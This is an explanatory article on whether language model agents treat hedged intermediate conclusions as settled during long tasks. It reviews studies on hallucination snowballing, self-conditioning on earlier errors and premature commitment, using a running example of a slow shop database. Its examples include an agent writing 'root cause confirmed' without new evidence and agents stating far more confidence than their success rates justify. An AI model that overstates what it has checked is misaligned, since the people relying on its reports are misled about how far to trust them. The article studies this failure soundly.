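# Do language model agents treat uncertain intermediate conclusions as settled facts during long tasks?

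## What counts as treating a tentative conclusion as settled

A language model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, works on a task in a loop until it finishes. On each pass, the model reasons about what to do, calls a tool such as a search engine or a command line, and reads the result. People use agents to write software, do research and look after computer systems. An agent reaches many intermediate conclusions that later steps depend on, and some of them are guesses.

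An agent may write early in a task that a claim is "probably" true, build on it for hours, and end up treating it as established. Finding out whether agents do this first requires a definition, because an agent can act on a claim while still regarding it as uncertain, just as an engineer can act on a hunch knowing that it is a hunch.

### How an agent works

Suppose an online shop's order page has become slow, and engineers give an agent access to the logs, code and database. At step 1 the agent reads the complaint. At step 2 it lists the slowest database queries, and one query on the orders table stands out. At step 3 it writes "probably a missing index". (An index is a sorted lookup structure that lets a database find a few rows without reading the whole table.) By step 30 the agent has written new code, changed several other queries to match and filed a report, all based on that line.

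The line at step 3 is an intermediate conclusion, a claim the agent reaches partway through a task and relies on later. The word "probably" is a hedge, wording that marks a claim as less than certain. The trajectory is the full record of the run, from the task to the final answer. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) models a trajectory as a chain of actions, observations and states of the environment. The agent can read its full interaction log, but it sees the outside system only through tool calls. So the agent at the shop never observes the cause of the slowness and has to infer a cause from command output to do its job.

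The software around the model, known as the scaffold, runs the loop. *Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026), a guide from Claude's maker Anthropic, includes simple code for a small research agent. On each turn, the code sends the model the task, the tool descriptions and every message so far. If the reply contains a tool call, the code runs the tool, adds the output to the list of messages and starts the next turn. The run ends when a reply contains no tool call.

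That list has to fit into the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, which engineers count in tokens (roughly, pieces of words). It fills fast. The research agent read eight long documents about laboratory organisms, and by its fifth turn it was carrying 335,279 tokens, about 96% of them file contents. Recall also gets worse as the window fills, well before the hard limit. Scaffolds therefore shorten or move the history, and they have several ways of doing so:

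- **Compaction** replaces old context with a summary that the model writes. In one of Isabella He's runs a summary of about 2,783 tokens took the place of everything before it. A text search of that summary found three out of three headline facts and none of three obscure details.
- **Tool-result clearing** deletes the output of old tool calls and leaves a placeholder. The agent's own sentences stay.
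- **Memory files** are notes that the agent saves outside the window and reads back later, often in a new session.
- **Subagents** are further agents that take on part of the job in a fresh window and report back. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, an online comparison of the company's advice with industry practice, gives the recommended length of such a report as 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

The compaction test was a single run, and its author picked the obscure details expecting compaction to drop them. Still, one of the three was a heterogeneity statistic, which measures how far the studies behind an average disagree, and readers need that kind of detail to judge how much to trust the average. Clearing, by default, starts at 100,000 tokens and keeps the three latest tool results, so the query list from step 2 could be removed while "probably a missing index" stays in the context. The agent can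 run the command again if something prompts it to.

Compaction, memory files and subagents all involve a handoff: a result passes to a step, session or agent that did not see where it came from. A hedge can drop out at any of them. Long tasks bring more handoffs, and tasks have been getting longer. In 2025 the testing organisation METR, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the best models of the time succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person around 110 minutes, and that this length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a later METR report, describe progress as still rapid. (The 110 minutes are human working time, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains; the agent's own running time may be quite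 different.)

### Being wrong and being too sure

Suppose the real cause is a reporting job that locks the orders table every afternoon. Then the guess at step 3 was wrong, and so are the new code, the altered queries and the report that relied on it. This is error propagation, in which a wrong claim causes mistakes in later steps, however certain the agent was of it. The agent may still have expressed the right amount of uncertainty. If it put the chance of a missing index at 70%, it should expect to be wrong in three out of ten such cases.

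Now suppose the index really is missing. At step 12, with no new evidence, the agent writes "root cause confirmed". The fix works, but the agent treated the claim as more certain than its evidence justified. A test that scores only the final result would pass this run and fail the other one, in which the agent did not overclaim. Success rates therefore cannot show whether agents keep track of uncertainty.

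The usual standard for stated confidence is calibration, agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write it as a condition on probabilities,

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p,$$

where *c* is the confidence the agent states and *Y* is 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong. In plain words, claims given 70% should be right 70% of the time. To measure it, researchers sort many claims into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. If an agent states 90% for forty claims and twenty-eight of them are right, that bin has a gap of 20 percentage points.

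Calibration is a property of a set of claims, not of a single claim, so "too sure" in one trajectory has to mean too sure for the evidence the agent had at that point. Even perfect calibration can be uninformative. Lin and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always states the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in telling good claims from bad.

### Ten inferences at 90%

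If an agent rounds "very likely" up to "yes", it matters little for one claim but can matter much more when a report depends on many. Suppose the final report rests on ten independent inferences, each with a 90% chance of being right, and fails if any of them is wrong. The chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

If the agent checks each inference, catches and corrects half the errors, and never flags a correct inference, each inference is then right 95% of the time. The chance that all ten are right rises to about 60%. If the agent caught and corrected nine in ten errors, that chance would be about 90%.

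Independence is the shakiest of these assumptions. For two inferences with success chances *a* and *b*, Lin and colleagues give an exact formula, which comes to

$$\Pr(\text{both right}) = ab + r\sqrt{ab(1-a)(1-b)}$$

Here *r* is the correlation between the two outcomes. Two independent inferences that are each right 90% of the time are both right 81% of the time; with a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 85.5%. For ten such inferences, the chance that all are right can be anywhere from zero to 90%. It is 90% if the errors always occur together, and zero if every run contains exactly one error, equally likely to fall at any step. Confidence can therefore be calibrated for each step but not for the whole chain. Lin and colleagues found a positive correlation between steps for both models they tested in ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, and multiplying the step probabilities gave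 estimates that were too pessimistic.

Multiplying the probabilities doesn't require independence if each 90% is the chance that an inference is right given that all the earlier ones were. The product is then the exact chance that every inference is right, however the steps are related. This interpretation also suits the database case, where "the new index will speed up the page" only makes sense if an index was missing.

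The other large assumption is that nothing corrects an error after it passes the check. Real agents retry failed commands and change plans. METR's earlier paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in the length of tasks agents can complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with stronger reasoning and tool use. Many intermediate conclusions are also unnecessary to the final answer. The 35% is therefore a poor forecast of how often agents fail, but it shows how much uncertainty can accumulate across ten reasonable-looking guesses, and how much an agent ignores if it treats each one as a fact in later steps.

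### When a working assumption becomes a fault

Acting on a guess is not a fault in itself, because an agent that waited for certainty would never finish. In the flight-booking example of Oh and colleagues, an agent that is uncertain early in the conversation should ask about dates, budget and layovers, and it can book with confidence once the answers and database queries have reduced that uncertainty. The test is whether the remaining doubt justifies the effort of reducing it.

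Lin and colleagues express this as the advantage of intervening, which is the expected value of the outcome if someone steps in now minus the expected value if the agent carries on. The expected benefit of checking one claim is roughly the chance that the claim is wrong, times the share of such errors the check would catch, times the value lost by continuing with the error. The agent should check if this benefit exceeds the value lost by running the check.

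Suppose the agent's guess about the slow database has a 30% chance of being wrong, and acting on a wrong guess until step 30 wastes two hours. Asking the database for its query plan, a listing of how it will fetch the rows, takes under a minute and would expose perhaps two thirds of wrong guesses. The check saves 24 minutes on average, so skipping it is a mistake. If the only available test were a six-hour replay of the day's traffic, the agent would do better to test the guess by acting on it, adding the index on a test copy and seeing what happened.

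How easily an error can be undone matters as much as how likely it is. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file, which does little harm, with sending an email to the wrong person, which cannot be undone. They use these examples to show that two runs with the same risk of failure may differ greatly in their need for intervention.

Being wrong can also do more damage later in a run. At step 3, a mistake about the missing index would lose the agent a few minutes, but at step 29, when the agent is about to change the live database, the same mistake could take the shop offline. A ten-minute check that was hardly worthwhile at the start is now clearly worthwhile, even if the evidence is the same and 70% is still the right figure. Relying on an unchecked assumption can therefore become a fault during the run because more depends on it.

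A working assumption is a claim the agent acts on while its uncertainty still affects what the agent does. The agent labels the claim as unconfirmed, checks it when the check is worth the effort, and drops it if the evidence turns against it. An agent treats a claim as settled when uncertainty about it no longer affects what the agent does. This is appropriate if the agent has properly tested the claim, but it is a fault if the evidence has not improved enough to justify the change. Nobody can weigh the effort and benefit of every possible check in a real session, so the definition gives firm verdicts only when the two are very unequal, such as when a check would take seconds and hours of work or an irreversible step depend on the claim.

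### Four observable signs

This definition describes behaviour, so an observer can look for the fault without deciding whether a language model believes anything. Researchers can study four signs of it.

**The qualifier disappears.** A qualifier is lost when a hedge, source or date attached to a claim is missing from a later version of it. For example, an agent might write "probably a missing index" at step 3 and "cause: missing index" in its notes at step 14. Researchers can detect this by comparing versions of the same claim across a trajectory, either in records of real sessions or in experiments where they plant a hedged remark and check whether the hedge is still there after a summary. They must also check that no confirmation arrived in between, since dropping "probably" after a successful test is correct. Wording is only partial evidence, because an agent may drop the word and still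 run the test.

**The agent skips an easy check.** Detecting this requires the log of tool calls, because a lucky guess and a tested conclusion can produce the same final answer. Researchers also need to know which checks were possible and how much effort each would have taken. Test environments with a known check built in give the clearest results. In records of real work, someone who understands the system has to judge whether the agent could have checked.

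**The agent does not revise its conclusion after seeing contrary evidence.** At step 18, the agent reads in the logs that the page is slow only between two and three in the afternoon, which a missing index does not easily explain, but it keeps writing the new code. Session records can reveal cases like this, but they seldom show whether the agent considered the evidence and discounted it or overlooked it. A better test is an experiment that includes the contrary observation in some runs, omits it from others, and compares what the agent does next. The same design can test for premature commitment, which means settling on one interpretation early enough to prevent useful revision.

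**Stated confidence does not reflect the steps it rests on.** At step 30, an agent might report that it is 95% sure of a conclusion that rests on ten untested inferences, each held at 90% confidence. One such report proves little, since some claims made at 95% confidence should turn out to be false. Researchers need many runs with known outcomes to compare stated confidence with accuracy. Good calibration would not be enough, because an agent could achieve it by reporting its long-run success rate on every task, without considering any of the steps. A study of this sign therefore also has to make an early step more or less doubtful and check whether the final confidence changes.

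## Models that build on their own earlier mistakes

The ten-inference calculation used a constant error rate. But a language model reads its own earlier output before it writes more, so a mistake at step 3 can make a different mistake at step 4 more likely. Researchers have tested this since 2023, mostly on puzzles far simpler than an agent's work, because they need to know the right answer at every step.

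### False answers and the claims that support them

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, designed so that justifying a wrong answer would require a false claim. The first set asks whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, and the answer is always yes. The second asks whether any US senator represented a certain state and studied at a certain college. Each question in the third lists twelve one-way flights among fourteen cities and asks whether they connect one particular city to another. The answer is always no in the second and third sets.

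The researchers asked GPT-4 whether 9,677 is prime. It answered no and gave the factorisation 13 × 745, which actually equals 9,685. When they asked in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, GPT-4 correctly answered that it is not.

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Zhang and colleagues used the term "hallucination snowballing" for cases where an early false answer leads a model to make further false claims, which it can reject when they are presented alone. When tested this way, GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, rejected 67% of its own false claims, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. In the version published a year later, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) added LLaMA2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, which rejected 94%.

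These figures average very different tasks. GPT-3.5 rejected 97% of its invented flights but only 37% of its false factorisations. A bias towards answering "no" may partly explain the prime-number result, since it could produce both the models' wrong "no" to the original question and their correct "no" to follow-ups about a factor. This bias can't explain the flight result, where the original mistake was a "yes".

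The problem starts when the model answers before reasoning. GPT-4 opened with "Yes" or "No" 96% of the time, and GPT-3.5 98% of the time. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that testing large numbers for primality, or tracing a route through many flights, takes more computation than one token allows. The opening word was therefore often little better than a guess. A model that has wrongly answered "No" about a prime number is likely to continue with a factorisation, which must be false because the number is prime.

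Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question put the reasoning before the answer. This is how many of the 500 questions in each set the models got wrong:

| Questions | GPT-3.5, direct | GPT-3.5, step by step | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 410 | 139 | 442 | 21 |
| Prime numbers | 339 | 2 | 374 | 37 |
| Senators | 153 | 0 | 435 | 0 |

Most of the mistakes went away, but snowballing remained common in the rest. In 55 of its 58 remaining wrong answers, GPT-4 made a false claim that it could reject when asked about it separately. In one flight puzzle, GPT-3.5 wrote at step 3 that three flights leave city E, when only two do. At step 4 it chose the invented flight as the only promising way forward. This error is closer to an agent's situation than a hasty "yes" or "no", because the next step relies on the false intermediate conclusion.

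### Errors planted in a running total

An agent's run is far longer than one answer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a task that most can do almost perfectly once, and had them repeat it many times. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. On each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with only the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and then 57. The model doesn't need to make its own plan or use outside knowledge.

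Even so, the best model in this experiment, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. (The 32B means 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.) For comparison, Sinha and colleagues do the same kind of sum as the ten-inference calculation, but in reverse: with a constant accuracy per step of *p* and no corrections, the chance of a perfect run falls to *s* after

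$$H_s(p) = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a perfect run would stay above one half for 68 steps. The models were not so steady: their accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on.

That decline could come from the text getting longer or from the mistakes in it. To tell these apart, the researchers replaced the model's past replies with artificial ones with a chosen error rate, then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. They counted a reply as correct if it updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

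Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the history contained no errors, so length alone reduced accuracy. It fell further as the share of planted errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes after seeing its own.

They then looked for things that might prevent it.

Larger models were better at handling long tasks, but not at handling errors in their history. Several models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy also fell as more errors were planted in it.

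Thinking mode removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. In this mode, a model writes out its reasoning before each answer, which developers train it to do by rewarding correct results. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking Gemma3, Google's open model, to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

**Self-verification prompts** were instructions to recheck the last total before each new turn and recalculate the whole sum if necessary. Gemma3 did better at first, but the extra text filled its context window sooner, and its accuracy then collapsed more sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the recheck.

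**Shortening the context window** to only the most recent turns let Gemma3-12B continue correctly for longer, and the shortest windows helped most. This works here because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns.

The result with thinking is the most encouraging, but it may not carry over to agents. The researchers read the Qwen3 models' reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers. A model can ignore those answers in this task because the dictionary and every word are still in the prompt, so it can add everything up again. An agent whose scaffold has cleared the old tool results may have only its own conclusion left.

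Sinha and colleagues also read failed agent runs from three established tests. They judged that self-conditioning, or something like it, appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks) and 33% on WebShop (online shopping). These are rough estimates, because the researchers had not planted the errors and it is often debatable which steps were wrong.

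### Inherited errors

Sinha and colleagues scored replies in a way that left out the simplest kind of damage, in which a model carries a wrong value forward and does everything else right. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored the carried value separately from the rest of the work. On each of 400 steps, Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, receives a record and has to write how many records it has processed so far, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers. The code and the sum are local processing, because the current record contains everything needed for them, but the model has to get the count from its own previous line.

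Without irrelevant text, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs. The rate of local processing errors hardly changed, at 0.77% of steps without the text and 0.58% with it.

In another experiment, Serval altered one of the model's replies shortly after step 100, making the count 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. A reminder of the true count before every message corrected each run within two steps. A single reminder was much less reliable. Of 15 runs in which irrelevant text had disrupted the count, five never recovered after the reminder, and four recovered temporarily before going wrong again.

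This is a pure case of error propagation, because each new line is correct given the one before. The model's behavior is also fairly understandable, since its instructions were to carry the count forward and nothing in the history suggested that one line was less reliable than the others. An agent that reads "cause: missing index" in its notes is in a similar position, because the note doesn't show how reliable that conclusion is.

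### Results on newer models

Most of these experiments used small or old models. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) included the more capable GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though their makers have since released stronger models. The researchers put wrong answers into the conversation as if the model had already given them, then asked the same question again. Accuracy fell by an average of 37% on spatial reasoning problems, and five earlier mistakes reduced it by 36% on coding problems. Thinking before answering did not prevent a drop in Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the spatial problems, although the researchers limited its thinking to 2,048 tokens.

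Another approach is to hide the model's earlier replies from it. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) split 48 maths problems into pieces and revealed one piece per turn, showing the model either the whole conversation so far or only the user's messages. GPT-4o-mini solved 90% of the problems when its replies were hidden and 69% when it could see them. Mistral-7B's score fell from 35% to 6%. Llama-4 Scout's fell from 96% to 85%, which could be chance with so few problems.

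Şenol also ran 100-turn conversations in which three models had to track budgets, stock and similar quantities. With the full history, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns, on questions of equal difficulty. Replacing the history with a correct summary of the current state kept accuracy 52 to 59 percentage points higher. The decline was hard to notice from the replies because their logical coherence fell far less than their accuracy. However, the summaries came from a program with access to the right answers, so the gain shows what perfect notes could achieve, and an agent's own notes may help less.

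Other results are more encouraging. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers altered one step in reasoning that had led to a correct answer, then made the model continue from there. The model reached a wrong answer in about 28% of cases, corrected the error in 27%, and reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 45%. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, planted errors in the reasoning of 13 models and found that small models lost 50–60% of their accuracy from arithmetic mistakes, while large ones lost much less. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model carried exact values through 196 tool calls, each dependent on the ones before. At 99% accuracy per call and with no corrections, only about one run in seven would get that far without a mistake.

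### Trust or imitation

Researchers offer two kinds of explanation for why a model does worse when its history contains mistakes. The first is that the model takes its earlier conclusion as a premise and reasons from it. The second is that the model imitates its earlier mistakes, because training teaches it to continue a text in a likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them. The difference matters for agents because labeling a claim in their notes "not yet checked" might make them more careful if the first explanation is right, but if they are imitating the notes, they may repeat the claim whatever its label.

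Imitation fits the running-total experiment better than trust in earlier totals does. A model that trusted the last total and added the next number correctly would have got full marks under Sinha and colleagues' scoring, but they saw new mistakes.

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured imitation more directly, though only in models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Scaffolds usually add a failed tool call and its error message to the history. Gumaan found that this raised the probability of the model choosing the same call again, out of four candidates, from 6% to 54%. Gumaan attributed 83% of the effect to the wording of the call, after testing a neutral message that didn't reveal whether the call had worked. Trust is a poor explanation for the repetition, since the history states that the call failed. Telling the model not to repeat the call did not help, but replacing the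 exact call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

Larger models show similar habits. In Şenol's experiment, Mistral-7B tended to keep asking for more information, as it had on earlier turns, even after it had received the last piece. This is a clear case of a model repeating itself, though it is close to the opposite of overconfidence. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports that models' final answers resembled their previous replies just as closely when the earlier conversation was poor as when it was good.

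In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of language model agents and found that, while writing a reply, the model drew heavily on words at the same position in its earlier replies. Clearing most of the history from time to time raised Qwen3-8B's average score on eight agent tasks from 54.4 to 68.9. But GPT-4o-mini scored higher on the household tasks with the full history (62.0) than with clearing (54.5), so clearing can also remove information that agents need.

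Imitation doesn't explain every case. When GPT-4 gave a false factorisation of 9,677, it had no earlier factorisation to copy and had to invent one that agreed with its "no". *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes conversations in which a model invented a detail early on, used it over several turns and reached a wrong answer because of it. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers attached a wrong final answer to correct reasoning that Qwen 2.5-3B had just written. The model followed the wrong answer over its own reasoning 69% of the time.

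Both explanations are probably right, but for different mistakes. Imitation explains well why models repeat actions and why they become less accurate when their history is full of errors. Something like trust seems necessary to explain why a model invents new support for an old claim. Serval's planted count fits either explanation, as Serval acknowledges.

### What happens to the uncertainty

These experiments are strong evidence that wrong claims lead to more errors, but much weaker evidence that agents treat *tentative* claims as settled. The claims were never marked as tentative, so the models had no qualifiers to drop. GPT-4's answer that 9,677 was not prime didn't include a "probably", and the planted totals were bare numbers.

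Skipping an easy check is another sign of this fault, and Zhang and colleagues' work bears on it. Models often rejected their own claims in response to a single short question, even though they had already used those claims in their answers. Evidently, a model that can spot an error may not look for it while building on the result.

Token probabilities also provide some evidence about uncertainty that models don't put into words. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured how spread out a model's next-token probabilities were during long factual answers. The spread jumped at the start of the first false claim and then halved within a single token. Further false claims were more likely after that. Across Qwen3 models of different sizes, a claim was between 1.08 and 1.71 times as likely to be false if the previous one had been false. The ratio was highest in the largest model,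 although larger models made fewer false claims overall. A model can give its next word a high probability even when the claim as a whole is doubtful, so the spread doesn't quite measure confidence in the claim.

Nam and colleagues asked seven small models the same multiple-choice questions 50 times each. After wrong answers appeared in the history, most of the models' answers became much more uniform. With ten repetitions, Gemma2-9B gave practically one answer per question, even though the repetitions added no evidence that the answer was right. An agent that restates a guess in its plan, notes and progress reports could be reinforcing that guess in a similar way, although the researchers tested repeated answers to a single question, not notes from a long task.

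Researchers could easily adapt the running-total task into a more direct test. They could plant the same wrong totals in two versions of the history, label them "not yet checked" in only one, and see whether the model recalculates more often in that version. They would have to do the same with correct totals, because a model that recalculated everything would seem careful even if the label had no effect.

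## Whether agents settle on one interpretation early

An agent that keeps returning to one guess may stop looking for others. If it settles on a missing index as the cause at step 3, it may never look for the reporting job that locks the orders table. Settling early saves time when the guess is right, so it counts as premature commitment only when it prevents useful revision.

Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether agents settle early. In one, repeated runs of the same agent had similar internal states by the fourth step. In the other, agents changed direction so often that their confidence halfway through predicted the result poorly.

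### Similar internal states by the fourth step

In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) tested an agent built on Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it 100 questions from HotpotQA, a test that often requires combining facts from several documents. The agent could search, retrieve documents and give an answer. It attempted each question ten times, with some randomness in its word choice so that the runs could differ.

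A model represents the text it has read and written so far as long lists of numbers, called hidden states. The researchers recorded the hidden state at the end of each step, about halfway up the model's 80 layers, and compared it across runs of the same question. Their measure is the average similarity over all pairs of runs,

$$\text{Sim} = \binom{n}{2}^{-1} \sum_{i<j} \cos(\mathbf{h}_i, \mathbf{h}_j),$$

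where **h**ᵢ is the hidden state of run *i* at a given step and *n* is the number of runs. Ten runs give 45 pairs. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they have no direction in common. Mehta and Datta call high similarity "representational commitment".

When a question's runs had more similar hidden states at step 4, their lengths also tended to vary less. The correlation was −0.35, with variation in length measured as how much the number of steps varied relative to its average. This is a modest link, accounting for about 12% of the variation between questions. It was stronger in another open model, Qwen-2.5-72B (−0.65).

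But runs may have similar hidden states simply because they have read the same documents. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted uniform runs better than the hidden states did (−0.63). When Mehta and Datta controlled for this similarity, the correlation with hidden states was only 0.09, which chance could easily explain. The correlation was also near zero (−0.02) on the hard questions, where an agent settling too soon would be most worrying.

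On 21 questions, the agent gave the same answer in at least six of ten runs but was right in at most two. Hidden-state similarity did not distinguish these questions from the 62 it usually got right, with averages of 0.90 and 0.93. Some of the 21 answers were probably correct but worded differently from the reference answers. Under the scoring used to form these groups, the agent failed 23 questions in all ten runs, yet the standard agent scored 92% in a later experiment that accepted looser matches.

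In that later experiment, Mehta and Datta added an instruction at step 3 to commit to a reasoning strategy, and in comparison runs they added filler text of the same length. Run lengths varied 28% less with the instruction than with the filler, but the difference from the unmodified agent was not significant after statistical correction. The instruction did not improve accuracy, which was 91% with the instruction, 90% with the filler and 92% with neither. The filler alone raised hidden-state similarity from 0.92 to 0.98 without making the runs more uniform.

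The measure therefore shows stability but not premature commitment. An agent that read a decisive document at step 2 and answered correctly every time would score just as high as one that jumped to a conclusion. Mehta and Datta acknowledge that they never observed an agent rejecting evidence that should have corrected it.

### Changing direction in long searches

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, studied longer runs. They took 200 questions from BrowseComp and 289 from its Chinese counterpart, which ask for facts that are hard to find on the web, and 157 from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. They tested five open models (Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-122B, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6), with eight attempts per question and up to 80 tool calls per attempt.

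At every step, the agent stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also calculated four measures from the model's token probabilities, such as perplexity, which is high when the model gave its words low probability. They scored each measure by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful run looks more certain than a randomly chosen failed one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

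Halfway through the runs, no measure scored above 0.60 on average, and all were still below 0.70 at 90% of the way. At the final step, stated confidence scored 0.85. Combining the measures did not improve early prediction. The agents were also far too confident at the halfway point, stating 77% confidence on average when only 31% of the runs went on to succeed.

The researchers' explanation is path switching, in which an agent abandons its current search direction. They searched the trajectories for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" and found at least one in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 switches per run. On Humanity's Last Exam, the figures were 37% and 1.3. A manual check suggested this method missed about a quarter of switches but hardly ever counted a false one.

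In one BrowseComp run, the agent had to find a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for the ambassador clue, then the Nobel clue, then both together, while its confidence fell from 70% to 55%. The combined search led it to the right answer, Francis L. Bartels. A rule that stopped runs when confidence fell would have ended this one just before it found him.

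Path switching is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is indirect. Confidence barely correlated with success before the last switch (below 0.15) and correlated more clearly five steps later (0.3 to 0.5). However, those later steps are also closer to the end of the task, when an agent has more information whether or not it has switched. Coding tasks give some further support, since confidence halfway through scored between 0.66 and 0.78 on TerminalBench, where agents work at a command line and switch less often.

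The stage-by-stage results also leave out runs shorter than 11 steps. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes a cluster of BrowseComp questions that agents answer in very few turns, because they already suspect the answer and need only one or two searches to confirm it. These short runs may be the ones where agents are most settled on an answer from the start.

An agent's hidden states may also show early signs of failure that its stated confidence does not. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of three small models playing a crafting game and using a simulated shop. In most cases the classifiers predicted failure from the first rounds, when predictions based on the agents' visible behavior were barely better than chance. However, the classifiers could be detecting task difficulty, and Mehta and Datta did no better than chance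 when they used hidden states to predict whether answers on HotpotQA were correct.

### Tasks revealed one piece at a time

A model that fills a gap in a request with an assumption may get no signal to reconsider, whereas a search that finds nothing useful gives an agent a reason to try something else. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split about 600 complete instructions from existing tests into pieces. In one example, the task is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks when Jay will be ready for the snowball fight, then reveals the remaining facts one at a time.

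The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while another model played the user. The six tasks ranged from programming and database queries to summaries. Scores were 39% lower on average when the instruction was split across several turns than when it was given complete. When a single message listed all the pieces, scores were 95% of those with the complete instruction, so splitting it had lost little information. Scores fell even when the conversation had only two turns.

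The models could still do the tasks, but much less reliably. Their best runs were only 16% worse, while the gap between good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled.

Laban and colleagues blame the failures on early answers. On the programming and maths tasks, conversations scored an average of 31 out of 100 when the model first tried to answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64 when it first tried in the last fifth. An early answer has to include guesses about the missing details, and later answers often kept those guesses. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from complete instructions. The comparison of early and late answers does not prove that answering early caused the failures, because a model that waits also has more information when it first answers.

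In a further test, which gives stronger evidence, the user repeated every piece in one message at the end of the conversation. GPT-4o then scored 77% across four tasks, compared with 91% when it received the same list with no earlier conversation. The last message contained everything it needed, so the earlier conversation must account for most of the 14-point difference. GPT-4o could have relied on its old assumptions or imitated its old answers.

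Newer models still have the problem. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 fell from above 90% to 48.5% in a version with four tasks. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers all six tasks and reports smaller losses of 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16 for Grok 4.5, compared with 19 for the older GPT-4o. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports the same kind of decline on questions that require several facts, even when the model could retrieve documents.

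Liu and colleagues argue that early assumptions are a reasonable response to missing information. Training encourages models to offer a helpful provisional answer, and the simulated user does not correct wrong assumptions, so a model may take the next message as approval. This explains well why a model guesses on the first turn, but it is less convincing for the last turn, when the model has all the information. To address the problem, they had a second model rewrite the whole conversation as one clear request, which raised GPT-5.2's score to 72.6%. But the answering model then saw only that request, so the improvement could have come from clearer wording or from hiding its earlier answers.

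*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* tested the second possibility by replacing the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average, rising by 22 on tasks that involve calling software functions but falling by 13 on programming, where the earlier replies presumably contained useful work. The researchers also took 157 conversations that had failed even though the model could solve the complete version of the task, and replaced one reply at a time. In 48% of them, at least one replacement led to success. That figure probably overstates the influence of single replies, because the researchers tried several replacements per conversation and some conversations might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway.

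### Keeping the premise while changing the search

An agent can change its approach many times while keeping the same premise. At the online shop, it might add an index on the customer column, then one on the date column, then rewrite the query, announcing a different approach each time. A program that counts such phrases would record several switches. But every attempt assumes that the database is slow to find rows, so the agent never checks for locks. When an attempt fails, the agent has much more reason to drop that attempt than to doubt the premise.

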